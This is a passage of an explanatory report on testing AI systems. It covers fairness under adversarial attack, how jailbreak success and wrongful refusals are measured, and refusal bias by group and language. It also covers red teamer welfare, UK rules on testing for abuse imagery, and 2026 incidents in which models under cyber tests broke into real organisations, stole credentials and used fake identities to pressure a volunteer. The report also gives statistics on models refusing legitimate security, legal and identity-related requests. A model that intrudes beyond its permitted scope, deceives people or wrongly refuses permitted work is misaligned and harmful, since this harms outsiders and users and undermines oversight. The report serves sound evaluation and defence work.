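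| Aim of the threshold | Threshold | Clustered group | Spread-out group | Clustered group, attacked | Spread-out group, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest ordinary errors | 0.24 | 10.8% | 35.2% | 17.4% | 40.9% |
| Fewest errors under attack | 0.48 | 6.9% | 39.8% | 11.9% | 45.7% |
| Equal ordinary errors | −0.33 | 25.2% | 25.2% | 35.7% | 30.3% |

The most robust threshold lies farther from the clustered group, because an attacker could otherwise push many of its members across it. This slightly lowers the average error under attack, from 29.1% to 28.8%, but raises the error rate of the spread-out group, which was already worse off. On ordinary inputs, the gap between the two groups' error rates grows from 24 to 33 percentage points.

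The fairness correction moves the threshold the other way, into the middle of the clustered group. The groups' ordinary error rates become equal, but the average error rate under attack rises to 33.0%, and the clustered group's rises from 17.4% to 35.7%. The group the correction was meant to help is still better off than before, even under attack, and would lose that benefit if a developer abandoned the correction because it reduced average robustness.

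Tran and colleagues also give an example with real photographs of faces, in which the same small perturbation changed the predictions of a fairness-trained network but not those of an ordinary one. Fairness corrections can also leave people exposed by moving the boundary just past them, which gives them the right answer but lets a small change flip it back. An important limit of the simple model is that everyone in a group has the same correct answer, whereas real groups contain both people who should get a loan and people who should not.

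Adversarial training can also increase a model's reliance on misleading cues. Suppose most pneumonia patients in a hospital's records were X-rayed with a portable machine, which leaves a mark on the image. A classifier that relies on the mark will do worse for pneumonia patients X-rayed with another machine. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyses how attacks affect such cues. If haze in the lungs gives a signal of strength 1 and the mark a signal of strength 2, an attack that reduces each by 0.5 leaves 0.5 and 1.5. The mark goes from twice as strong as the haze to three times as strong, so a model trained on attacked images relies on it more.

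If the haze is the stronger signal, the same training helps the unusual patients instead. Wang and colleagues also found that attacks with a per-feature limit could reduce reliance on a misleading cue when the training data were only moderately skewed. They used artificial data, so a hospital would still need to compare results for patients who do and don't fit the usual pattern.

### When one fairness measure reverses another

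Developers can combine adversarial training with a limit on unfairness, but they have to choose which kind of unfairness to limit. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tested this on models that predict whether someone earns over $50,000. They used 45,222 census records and hid each person's sex from the models. They compared men and women with two measures:

- The demographic parity difference is the share of men predicted to have high incomes minus the share of women.
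- The equal opportunity difference is the same subtraction among only the people who really have high incomes.

Their attacks changed six numerical features, such as age and working hours. The table shows a small neural network's results under the strongest attack, averaged over three training runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the network's success rates on people with high and low incomes. A negative difference means women had the higher rate.

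| Training | Balanced accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.8% | 24.2 points | 6.4 points |
| Adversarial | 74.2% | 18.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Adversarial, with a moderate parity limit | 71.1% | 9.6 points | −9.8 points |
| Adversarial, with the tightest parity limit | 67.0% | 2.9 points | −22.5 points |

Adversarial training made the model more accurate under attack and kept the attack from widening the demographic parity difference much. It barely reduced the difference without an attack, from 18.6 points to 18.3. Adding the moderate limit halved the parity difference under attack, but the equal opportunity difference changed direction and stayed about the same size. Judged by demographic parity alone, the tightest limit would have seemed to nearly solve the problem.

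For example, suppose 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women have high incomes, and a model must predict high incomes for 20 people in each group. Even if it picks high earners first, it finds only 20 of the 30 high-earning men, or 67%, but all 10 high-earning women. Demographic parity holds exactly, but the equal opportunity difference is −33 points.

Most of the improvement in parity came from predicting high income for fewer men. On unaltered records, the moderate limit lowered the neural network's rate of high-income predictions by 6.4 percentage points for men and raised it by 1.8 for women. If a bank used such predictions to approve loans, it would narrow the gap mainly by refusing more men. Reports should therefore give each group's rates as well as the difference between them.

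Three training runs are too few to establish exactly where the reversal happens. It occurred in 18 of the 24 sequences that Rivas and Frank tracked run by run, and near the crossing point the variation between runs was larger than the average difference. The test attack took only ten steps from one random starting point, so a longer attack might have done more damage. But the reversal also appeared on unaltered records, so it does not depend on the attack.

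### Image classes and groups of people

As Rivas and Frank point out, the groups compared in image studies of "robust fairness" are often the classes that a model chooses between, such as cats and trucks, rather than groups of people. For example, *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier of small photographs with an average robust accuracy of 52.1%, but only 24.2% and 30.9% on its two hardest classes. The researchers made the training labels more certain for hard classes and less certain for easy ones. Robust accuracy on the two hardest classes rose to 30.2% and 39.1%, and the average barely changed.

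Comparing robustness across classes is useful if the hard class is a disease or a pedestrian, because errors on that class affect the people who depend on it being recognized correctly. But a classifier that is equally robust on cats and trucks could still be much easier to attack on photographs of older people. To check for this, a tester needs to know which group each person belongs to.

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, April 2026) presents an audit method that also compares classes. It works on finished models without attacking them. For each image, the auditor subtracts the model's confidence in the strongest wrong class from its confidence in the correct class, then multiplies the difference by about 1.25. This score, set to zero if the model is wrong, is a lower bound on the size of change needed to flip the answer. The auditor averages the scores by class and reports the worst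 class, the gap between the best and worst classes, and other measures of inequality.

Shah and colleagues applied the method to 22 models from RobustBench. Of the 17 models that classify small photographs, 13 were weakest on cats and the other four on dogs. They found that models with higher overall scores tended to have a wider range of scores across classes, which they described as a tension between robustness and fairness.

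Shah and colleagues' figures also support a more favourable reading. The model with the narrowest range, 0.11, scored 0.047 on its worst class, while another with a range of 0.32 scored 0.335 on its worst. The second model scored higher on every class, so choosing the first because it is more equal would not protect any class. Relative inequality, which they measure with a version of the Gini coefficient used for incomes, was lower in the highest-scoring models. The scores depend on how confident a model tends to be, so they may exaggerate the difference between the first two models. Even so, an auditor should look at the worst class's score before the range.

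An auditor could use the same calculation for groups of people, but the margins of error would be large for small groups. With 1,000 images in each of ten classes, the method guarantees each score to within 0.069, with 95% confidence. The margin for the range is twice that, 0.137, so even the 0.11 range could be due to chance. For a group of 100 people in a two-group comparison, the margin for a single score would be about 0.19, which is larger than the overall score of several of the models.

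### The cost of finding out

Comparing groups requires labels for each person, and collecting them can cause harm. An employer could use a file of people's race, religion or health to discriminate, and a thief could use it for blackmail. Members of small groups are also easier to identify in published results and can be more exposed to membership inference. Dividing groups further increases both of these risks and makes the results less precise. If a tester splits 100 people into four groups of 25 by age and sex, the margin of error at 40% robust accuracy grows from about 10 percentage points to 19.

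Instead of asking people which group they belong to, testers sometimes guess from names, addresses or photographs. Wrong guesses mix the groups together and can hide a gap between them. In the example with 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, suppose the tester guesses correctly for 90% of each group. The tester then labels 180 people as group B, but half of them belong to group A. If the wrong guesses are unrelated to robustness, the measured robust accuracy is 50% for group B and 59.8% for group A. The measured gap is less than 10 points, while the true gap is 20.

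Guessing can also offend people or expose something they chose to keep private. It is usually better to invite volunteers to state their own group, let them decline, and have a separate organisation hold the labels and return only group totals. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the report should include the number who declined. If the test finds that one group is much easier to attack, the tester should tell the developer before publishing, because attackers could use the result to choose whom to target.

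The same comparison is useful for language models, which may produce more wrongful refusals for some groups or languages than for others.

### The EU rule on sensitive data

European law gives special protection to some personal data, including data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions and health. In July 2026 the European Union amended its AI Act to let more organisations use such data to look for bias. The EU published the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 24 July, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

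The new rule is Article 4a. A law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, explains that providers of high-risk AI systems may exceptionally process sensitive data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The conditions include:

- Other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not achieve the purpose.
- Technical limits restrict any re-use of the data.
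- The provider protects the data with state-of-the-art security.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias.

Another law firm, DLA Piper, notes that a provider has to meet all of the safeguards. The article also extends the permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models (deployers are organisations that use a system).

Lawmakers disagreed about how strict the legal test should be. In January 2026, two EU data protection bodies recommended that such processing continue to be allowed only where strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported. The final agreement reinstated the strict necessity standard, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

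Sex and age are not among the specially protected categories, so a tester can compare men and women without relying on Article 4a, although ordinary data protection law still applies. To compare racial groups, a provider should first consider whether synthetic faces or invented applications would be good enough and, if not, record why. The permission in Article 4a covers providers and deployers, so an independent researcher would probably need participants' consent or another legal basis.

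The duty to delete the data could make repeated testing difficult. Retraining can change a group gap, as it did for group B, so each new version needs another test. A provider that has deleted its labels after correcting one version may have to ask people for them again. It could reduce this burden by keeping a panel of volunteers who agree in advance to repeated tests and can withdraw at any time. The provider would need to check that consent gives it a separate legal basis for keeping their data.

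## Testing language model safeguards and counting wrongful refusals

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and many add filters that check requests and replies. Testing these safeguards is a kind of robustness testing, but it has no equivalent of the pixel budget ε, because an attacker can completely reword a request and still ask for the same thing. The threat model has to limit other things, such as how many attempts attackers get and what they know about the safeguard.

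The basic score is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the model to do what the attacker wants. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. For this reason, in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent every request 10 times.

Attackers also learn from their failures, which testing with a fixed list of attacks doesn't capture. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), attackers who adapted to each of 12 recent defences beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although almost no attacks had succeeded in the original tests of most of these defences. A good test includes time for red teamers to adapt, even though the work can strain them, and its results include the number of attempts they made.

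### Judging the replies

A chatbot's reply is harder to score than an image classifier's label, which is either right or wrong, because a chatbot may answer half of a dangerous question or answer all of it uselessly. Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers, describes its scoring rules for cybersecurity in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026). Graders score the request before they read the reply, because a dangerous reply can make an innocent request look malicious. They then judge how much closer the whole conversation brought the user to causing harm. The testers also write four versions of each topic to check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises, and they count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

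In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) used up to seven yes-or-no questions to judge each reply to an adversarial prompt about national security or public safety. Each question covers one item the reply might give away and has a weight from 1 to 3 for severity. If three questions have weights of 3, 2 and 1, a reply that gives away only the last two items scores 3 out of 6, or 50%. The most accurate single language model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, refused to assess so many replies that it covered only 77.4% of them, so the researchers used a panel of three other models.

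The choice of judge can change the result a lot, as it can in the cue tests of written reasoning. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used two language models to judge replies from 21 models that anyone can download. The two judges' figures had a correlation of 0.990 for wrongful refusals but only 0.356 for harmful replies. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful replies to hostile prompts was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other.

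### Why the attack success rate is not enough

A model that refuses every request has a perfect attack success rate of zero but is useless, so testers also need the wrongful refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that the model refuses. The table shows both kinds of failure for five of the models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested.

| Model | Legitimate requests refused | Harmful requests given a harmful reply |
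|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Falcon has the best figure in the last column, but it refuses almost 12 times as many legitimate requests as Qwen. Airavata does badly on both measures. Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.032), though that is too few models to rule out a moderate one. Even so, making a given filter stricter usually causes it to refuse more legitimate requests as well as more harmful ones.

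Some older tests of wrongful refusal have become so easy that they can no longer separate good models from better ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found the classic wrongful refusal tests close to saturated. Lee and colleagues made a harder test by pairing each of their 1,235 attacks with a legitimate request on the same topic, written to be close to the borderline. Solar Open, a Korean model, had one of the lower harm scores but refused about 19% of the legitimate requests. None of the 14 models kept its harm score below 15% while refusing fewer than 2% of the legitimate requests.

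The count also depends on what the tester calls a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructs human raters to count a reply as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user asked for. Lee and colleagues count a partial or high-level answer as an answer. A reply that gives only a few general tips could therefore count as a refusal in the first study and an answer in the second.

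Keyword searches can miscount refusals because of a single character. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) searched replies for phrases such as "I can't" and found 71 refusals in one dataset. The search had missed 20 refusals that used a curly apostrophe, all of them in reply to prompts about North Koreans. Including them raised the ratio of refusals about North Koreans to refusals about Americans from 1.15 to 1.76.

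### A filter that stops 950 attacks

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. A filter that catches 95% of attacks and refuses 1% of legitimate requests stops 950 attacks and refuses 9,990 legitimate requests. About 91% of its refusals are therefore wrongful.

As with membership inference, a test on equal numbers of attacks and legitimate requests would hide the problem. With 1,000 of each, the same filter would wrongly refuse only 10. Developers should apply the two rates to their own traffic before deciding whether a filter is good enough.

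### Attackers and users in *Gandalf the Red*

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, propose a framework that models attackers and legitimate users separately. Both have conversations with the chatbot and can respond to what it does. Security is the share of attackers who never succeed, and usability can be the share of users who finish without a refusal. The developer then looks for the defence with the highest value of:

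(1 − λ) × security + λ × usability

where λ, between 0 and 1, states how much weight usability gets.

Failure rates are much higher when scored over whole conversations than over single messages. If the filter in the example treated every message independently, an attacker with 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, because 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. A legitimate user who sent 20 messages would have an 18% chance of at least one refusal.

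The researchers collected realistic attacks by running an online game in which players tried to make a chatbot reveal a password. A player who enters the right password has succeeded, so no one has to judge whether the attack worked. In October and November 2024, 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts to randomly assigned combinations of models and defences. The researchers measured usability with 1,000 ordinary prompts and 60 legitimate ones written to look suspicious.

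A defence can make a chatbot less useful without causing it to refuse anything. When the developer's instructions told the model to guard the password, its replies to ordinary requests became shorter and their content changed. Length is a rough measure of quality, since a short reply can be better than a long one, but a test that counted only refusals would have missed the change. Usability also differed greatly between the ordinary and the suspicious-looking prompts, so a developer needs to test with requests like those its users send.

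Combining defences helped because they caught different attacks. Only 14.5% of attacks were caught by all three main defences. But refusing whenever any one of them flags a request also combines their wrongful refusals. Another approach was to end a conversation after a set number of refusals. With the combined defence and a limit of three, this stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every individual defence, but it reduced usability.

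The harm from such a limit can fall on very few people. In the example with independent messages, ending the conversation at the third refusal cuts the attacker's chance of success from 64% to 14% and locks out about one in 1,000 users who send 20 messages. But a user whose work makes the filter refuse a third of their messages would be locked out 98% of the time.

The game covers only password theft. Pfister and colleagues also built their longer user conversations by joining unrelated single messages, whereas real users may rephrase a refused request or give up, so the usability results for the limit on refusals are less certain than the attack results.

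### Who gets refused

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) found in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that leading models refused 43.8% of security workers' legitimate requests for help with making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those for help with analysing malware. Telling the model that the work was authorised made refusals more common. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found a similar effect when small models were told that a request came from legal or judicial work.

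Requests that mention religion or ethnicity can also trigger refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latino people, compared with 8.61% of harmless prompts overall. A similar model refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts in polite language, which is a legitimate request. Depending on the model and the collection of posts, the models refused or added moral advice in about 3–32% of cases. The researchers compared each group's share of the refusals with its share of the posts:

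bias ratio = group's share of refusals / group's share of posts

A ratio of 1 means the group is neither over- nor under-represented. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for politics, and also above 1 for sexual orientation. It was close to 1 for disability (0.99) and below 1 for gender (0.81). The models also refused posts more often when the posts were more toxic, so part of the difference between groups may come from how hateful the posts about each group were.

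Models can also protect some groups from hostile requests more than others. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models refused to produce harmful content about Jews, Muslims and transgender people more often than about Christians, men and heterosexuals. The refusals were correct, and the models failed by answering the rest of the requests.

Kashif and colleagues asked three small models about situations such as renting a room to someone, varying the person's nationality and mental health. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The other two models refused none. Declining twice as often for one nationality wouldn't be justified even if a chatbot should decline to judge a stranger from such a description. Every prompt described the person's mental health, so the experiment can't show how often a health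 condition alone causes a refusal.

Many bias tests would miss this gap because they discard refusals before scoring. When Kashif and colleagues included the refusals, most of the seven scoring tools either scored polite refusals as unbiased or flagged nearly everything, so North Koreans looked better treated. One word list showed a larger gap, but only because it contained "can", which matched "I can't". As with group gaps in classifiers, the simplest remedy is to report each group's refusal rate separately.

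### Stated identity and dialect

Users rarely state their race, but the way they write may suggest it. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two models, Qwen and Gemma, to complete sentences from Wikipedia. Some prompts began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male", and others gave the instruction in African American English or Singlish, an informal English spoken in Singapore. Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for users who said they were Black than for those who said they were white.

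In Haq and Saldías's tests, Gemma gave evasive replies to 630 of roughly 2,200 prompts that stated a Black identity. With no stated identity, it did so for 116 of about as many prompts in African American English and 95 in standard English. Stating the identity seems to have caused the problem, since leaving it out solved it in either dialect. Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect gets around safeguards, because it brought refusals close to zero, but only Singlish, with 16 evasive replies, did clearly better than standard English. Just 38 of the 1,743 failures were outright refusals. The rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt, which are annoying but easier to get past. The researchers wrote the dialect instructions with help from a language model, so native speakers might get different results.

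In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B initially refused 11% of paired prompts in both standard and African American English, and two other models refused almost none. After training meant to make it fairer, Llama refused less often in both dialects, but its refusal rate was now higher for African American English (5.46%) than for standard English (2.85%).

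*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that the choice of model had the largest effect on wrongful refusals, followed by the task and then the user's stated identity. Newer models generally refused less, although newer versions of Gemma refused more.

### Languages that tests neglect

Early tests found much weaker safeguards in languages with little training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach in which unsafe requests got past one widely used model's safeguards less than 1% of the time in English and 79% of the time in those languages.

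The gap has closed for many models since then. Lee and colleagues repeated a 2024 test on 13 more recent models and found that, on average, they gave unsafe replies to 24.5% of requests in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, compared with 22.2% in four widely used languages. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). But some models still had large gaps, including 17.4 percentage points for Llama 3.1-8B and 8.8 for Mistral Large 3.

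Zhang and colleagues used the same test on 61 combinations of models and settings. For 22 of them, English was the least safe language, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The 22 include every version of Grok in the study, so they amount to far fewer independent results. Some extreme scores came from badly mistranslated test items, which native speakers could have caught.

Translating an English test can also make a model look safer than it is. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, harm scores were about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, but testers had used American models to refine many of the attacks. When the researchers replaced the attacks with plain requests, the average difference shrank to 0.9 points, and the five open-source models complied more often in Korean. Some models also refused legitimate requests about twice as often in Korean, so part of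 the apparent safety was extra caution. Testers who know the language and the country should write and adapt the attacks.

Speakers of neglected languages can get too many refusals as well as too little protection. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports how often models wrongly refused harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. A Llama model refused 25.0% of them in Amharic and 4.8% in Dutch, while an Olmo model refused 6.5% in Amharic and 38.9% in Dutch. A developer therefore can't assume that two models will have problems in the same languages. Safety training in many languages cut the Llama model's rates to 0.0% in Amharic and 0.5% in Dutch.

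A chatbot may also fail to understand the request. *TukaBench* (2026) tested English and six African languages, and found that models often refused close to half of harmless prompts and went off topic more in the African languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) warns that testers can mistake garbled replies for refusals, which makes a model look safer than it is. Testers should count the two separately, because a model that produces nonsense in Swahili may give harmful answers once its developer improves its Swahili.

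### When many wrongful refusals are worth it

Suppose the developer in the earlier example makes the filter stricter, so that it catches 99% of attacks and refuses 3% of legitimate requests. It stops 40 more attacks and refuses 19,980 more legitimate requests, or about 500 for each extra attack stopped. This is worthwhile only if the average extra attack would do more than about 500 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

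The stricter filter does more harm than good if the attacks are attempts to get rude jokes, but it is easy to defend if even a few could help someone make a biological weapon, because a refusal only takes up some of a user's time, while the weapon could kill people. Oathout and colleagues argue that a model that refuses by default does little harm in most dangerous areas, because most people who ask for dangerous details shouldn't have them.

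They make an exception for cybersecurity, where most of the people asking are developers, students and defenders. Refusing also protects less when attackers can get help elsewhere. On their 1,849 test prompts, the most permissive downloadable model gave harmful help 44% of the time, while the two best closed models did so less than 1% of the time. The argument that attackers can go elsewhere is weaker for dangerous knowledge that no available model will provide. Some wrongful refusals are also serious, such as refusing to tell a parent what to do about a child who has swallowed a poison.

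A developer can reduce wrongful refusals by applying the strict filter only to the most serious topics. If 1% of the legitimate requests concern those topics, a 3% refusal rate blocks about 300 of them instead of 29,970. For professionals who are still refused, the developer could check credentials outside the conversation, since anyone can type that their work is authorised.

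## Protecting testers and bystanders

Testing a chatbot's safeguards can harm the tester. To find out whether a chatbot would help a man stalk his former partner, a red teamer has to write what such a man might write, read the reply, and reword the request until the chatbot complies or the red teamer gives up. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that playing the attacker can damage testers' mental health, and that employers should treat this risk as a workplace safety issue.

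### Evidence about red teamers

Much of the concern for testers comes from the experience of content moderators, who remove violent and abusive posts from social media. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, point out that testers and moderators deal with nearly the same subjects, including child abuse, self-harm and terrorism. They warn that AI companies could repeat the mistake of social media companies, which neglected moderators' wellbeing for too long.

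Neither paper reports measurements of red teamers' health. Gillespie and colleagues say their essay does not rest on a particular empirical study, though it draws on their earlier research into the work behind AI systems. Its firmest claims are about who does the testing. For example, Anthropic's researchers told several hundred untrained online workers to make a chatbot behave badly, and more than 2,000 volunteers attacked chatbots at a hacking conference in 2023.

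Pendse and colleagues base their proposed protections for red teamers on comparisons with content moderators, actors, mental health professionals and conflict photographers. Each comparison fits only part of red teaming. Unlike red teamers, moderators don't write the disturbing material they see, and actors who play cruel people know how the scene will end. Red teaming could be more or less harmful than any of these jobs, and only research on red teamers can show which.

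Red teamers could easily copy some of these professions' habits. Actors often have a routine for leaving a role behind, so a red teamer could take a fixed break after each session of playing an abuser. Therapists discuss difficult cases with a supervisor, and red teamers could have regular confidential sessions with a counsellor. Testing software could blur images until the tester needs to see the details, as some moderation software does.

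These measures are cheap enough to adopt now, but the case for them is based on analogy rather than trials with red teamers. A large developer could run such a trial by introducing the measures in some teams a few months before others and comparing the teams' answers to anonymous surveys. An outside organisation should collect the answers, because testers may hide their distress if they think they could lose work by reporting it.

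Gillespie and colleagues note that employees may be unable to refuse a red teaming task, and that confidentiality agreements may stop them from raising concerns publicly. Companies also send some of this work to contractors overseas, where labour protections are harder to enforce. Employers should let testers turn down a topic without losing pay, and confidentiality agreements should explicitly allow testers to talk to a doctor or therapist.

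### Automated attackers

Programs can write attacks and judge the replies, so people have much less to read. Suppose a program makes 10,000 attempts and 200 succeed. A person who checks every success and 100 randomly chosen failures reads 300 conversations instead of 10,000. But two-thirds of those 300 contain harmful replies, compared with 2% of the full set, so each hour of work may be harder to bear. Employers should therefore limit the hours reviewers spend on this material.

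Programs also tend to test for the failures their developers thought of. Gillespie and colleagues describe how social media companies that relied on their own employees underestimated the harms faced by women and by racial and sexual minorities. Someone who has received coded threats may recognise one that an automated judge scores as harmless. That is a good reason to include people with such experience, but recounting their mistreatment for a company's benefit can burden them. Companies should pay them properly and let them choose their topics.

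It makes sense for programs to repeat known attacks on each new version of a model, so that people can spend their time on new kinds of attack and doubtful replies.

### Material that is illegal to create

Testing for child sexual abuse images poses a legal problem even when the testing is automated. In the United Kingdom, creating or possessing such an image is a crime even if the child in it does not exist. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that developers and child protection groups therefore cannot directly test whether a model would produce one. Most companies rely on indirect methods. For example, a tester could switch off the image generator and test only the filter that reads requests. This shows which requests get past the filter, but not what the generator would have made.

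Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister change this by making regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution for a list of offences. The list also covers extreme pornography and fake intimate images of adults. The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, make breaking them a crime punishable with a fine, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

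Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but a developer that creates these images in a test can't rely on the new defence until the government makes regulations and Parliament approves them. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have made any. The Act also creates an offence of making or possessing an AI tool designed to produce such images, with a maximum sentence of five years, but the published text lists that offence as not yet in force.

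Ministers plan to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to test whether AI models can generate child abuse images, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online, supports the plan. It had recorded 426 AI-related cases by November 2025, up from 199 in 2024, as Digital Watch reported in *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* (2025). The main argument for testing is that developers can't fix a weakness they aren't allowed to look for. At present, the authorities can only remove images after someone has created and shared them.

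One argument against the scheme is that a successful test creates the material it is meant to prevent. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt observe in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that this material does harm as soon as it exists, even if nobody shares it. The image could resemble a real child, leak, or distress the tester. PublicTechnology reported in *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) that the government planned to set up a group of experts to guard against leaks and support testers' wellbeing.

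Other critics think the scheme does too little. The NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed it but said testing should be compulsory. AISI acknowledges that tests before release can't fully prevent misuse, because offenders can alter models they download and run on their own computers.

Pfefferkorn nevertheless supports such tests. *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes her proposal that the US Congress protect companies from prosecution when they test their own models. The case for authorised testing is strong where indirect methods leave real doubt, provided that testers create as few images as possible.

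Ordinary safeguard tests repeat each request to estimate a success rate, but here one successful attempt proves that the safeguard can fail, so the tester should stop there and report it. If no attempt succeeds, the tester can still put an upper limit on the rate. A safeguard that failed 1% of the time would withstand 300 independent attempts with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 failed attempts, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that this kind of attack succeeds less than about 1% of the time.

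### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, AI models taking cybersecurity tests got into the computer systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. These were capability tests, which measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. Developers often switch off safeguards for these tests, which makes an accident more dangerous. But a robustness test of an AI agent that can send emails or run code could also affect outsiders, so it needs much the same precautions.

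Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations. They took login details from one organisation and reached a database with several hundred rows of its real data. They also took login details from a security company after harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

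The tests ran in environments built by Irregular, which tests models for developers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular reports that one of its fictional companies shared a name with a real website, and that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. According to Semafor, models from OpenAI and Meta also reached outside organisations during Irregular's tests.

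A small risk per run adds up over a large test. At Anthropic's figure of about 1 run in 23,500, a test with 10,000 runs would have a 35% chance of at least one intrusion if the runs were independent. Four of the six runs with intrusions affected the same organisation, so the risks were not really independent, but a developer still can't ignore a failure just because it is rare.

The best-documented victim is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several login credentials. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside investigators, informed the police and advised its users to replace their access tokens. When it published the disclosure, it didn't know that the intruder was a group of OpenAI's models taking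 a test.

Hugging Face also ran into wrongful refusals during its investigation. It first asked leading commercial models to analyse records of the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It then used a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), another internal team had seen models gain forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related problem in early July did not grasp what it meant. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used lessons from this incident to improve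 its monitoring.

AISI describes an incident of its own in *Incident Report* (2026). It had given models internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, the models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, a model invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting harmful code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no lasting harm.

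AISI's rate of 8% is far higher than Anthropic's, but the two figures measure different things. AISI counted failed attempts as well as successful ones, and the models it tested had open internet access and a task that was sometimes set up wrongly. The table compares how long each problem went unnoticed.

| Tester | Activity began | Tester noticed | Tester told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April, in the earliest case | 23–24 July | 27 July (one organisation not yet reached by 30 July) |
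| OpenAI | About 10 July at Hugging Face | 19–20 July | By 21 July |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | By early August |

AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the first alert, but the activity had by then gone on for up to three days. Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Bloomberg that many security experts would see the failures as sloppy and that an ordinary cybersecurity company could face lawsuits for similar mistakes (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*).

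### A procedure for containing a test

These failures, and the changes that the organisations made afterwards, suggest five steps for anyone testing a system that can act outside a conversation:

1. Isolate the test. Remove every route to the internet and supply the necessary tools from a local copy. If the test can't work without the internet, allow only a short list of addresses. Give fictional companies web addresses that end in ".test" or ".example", which nobody can register.
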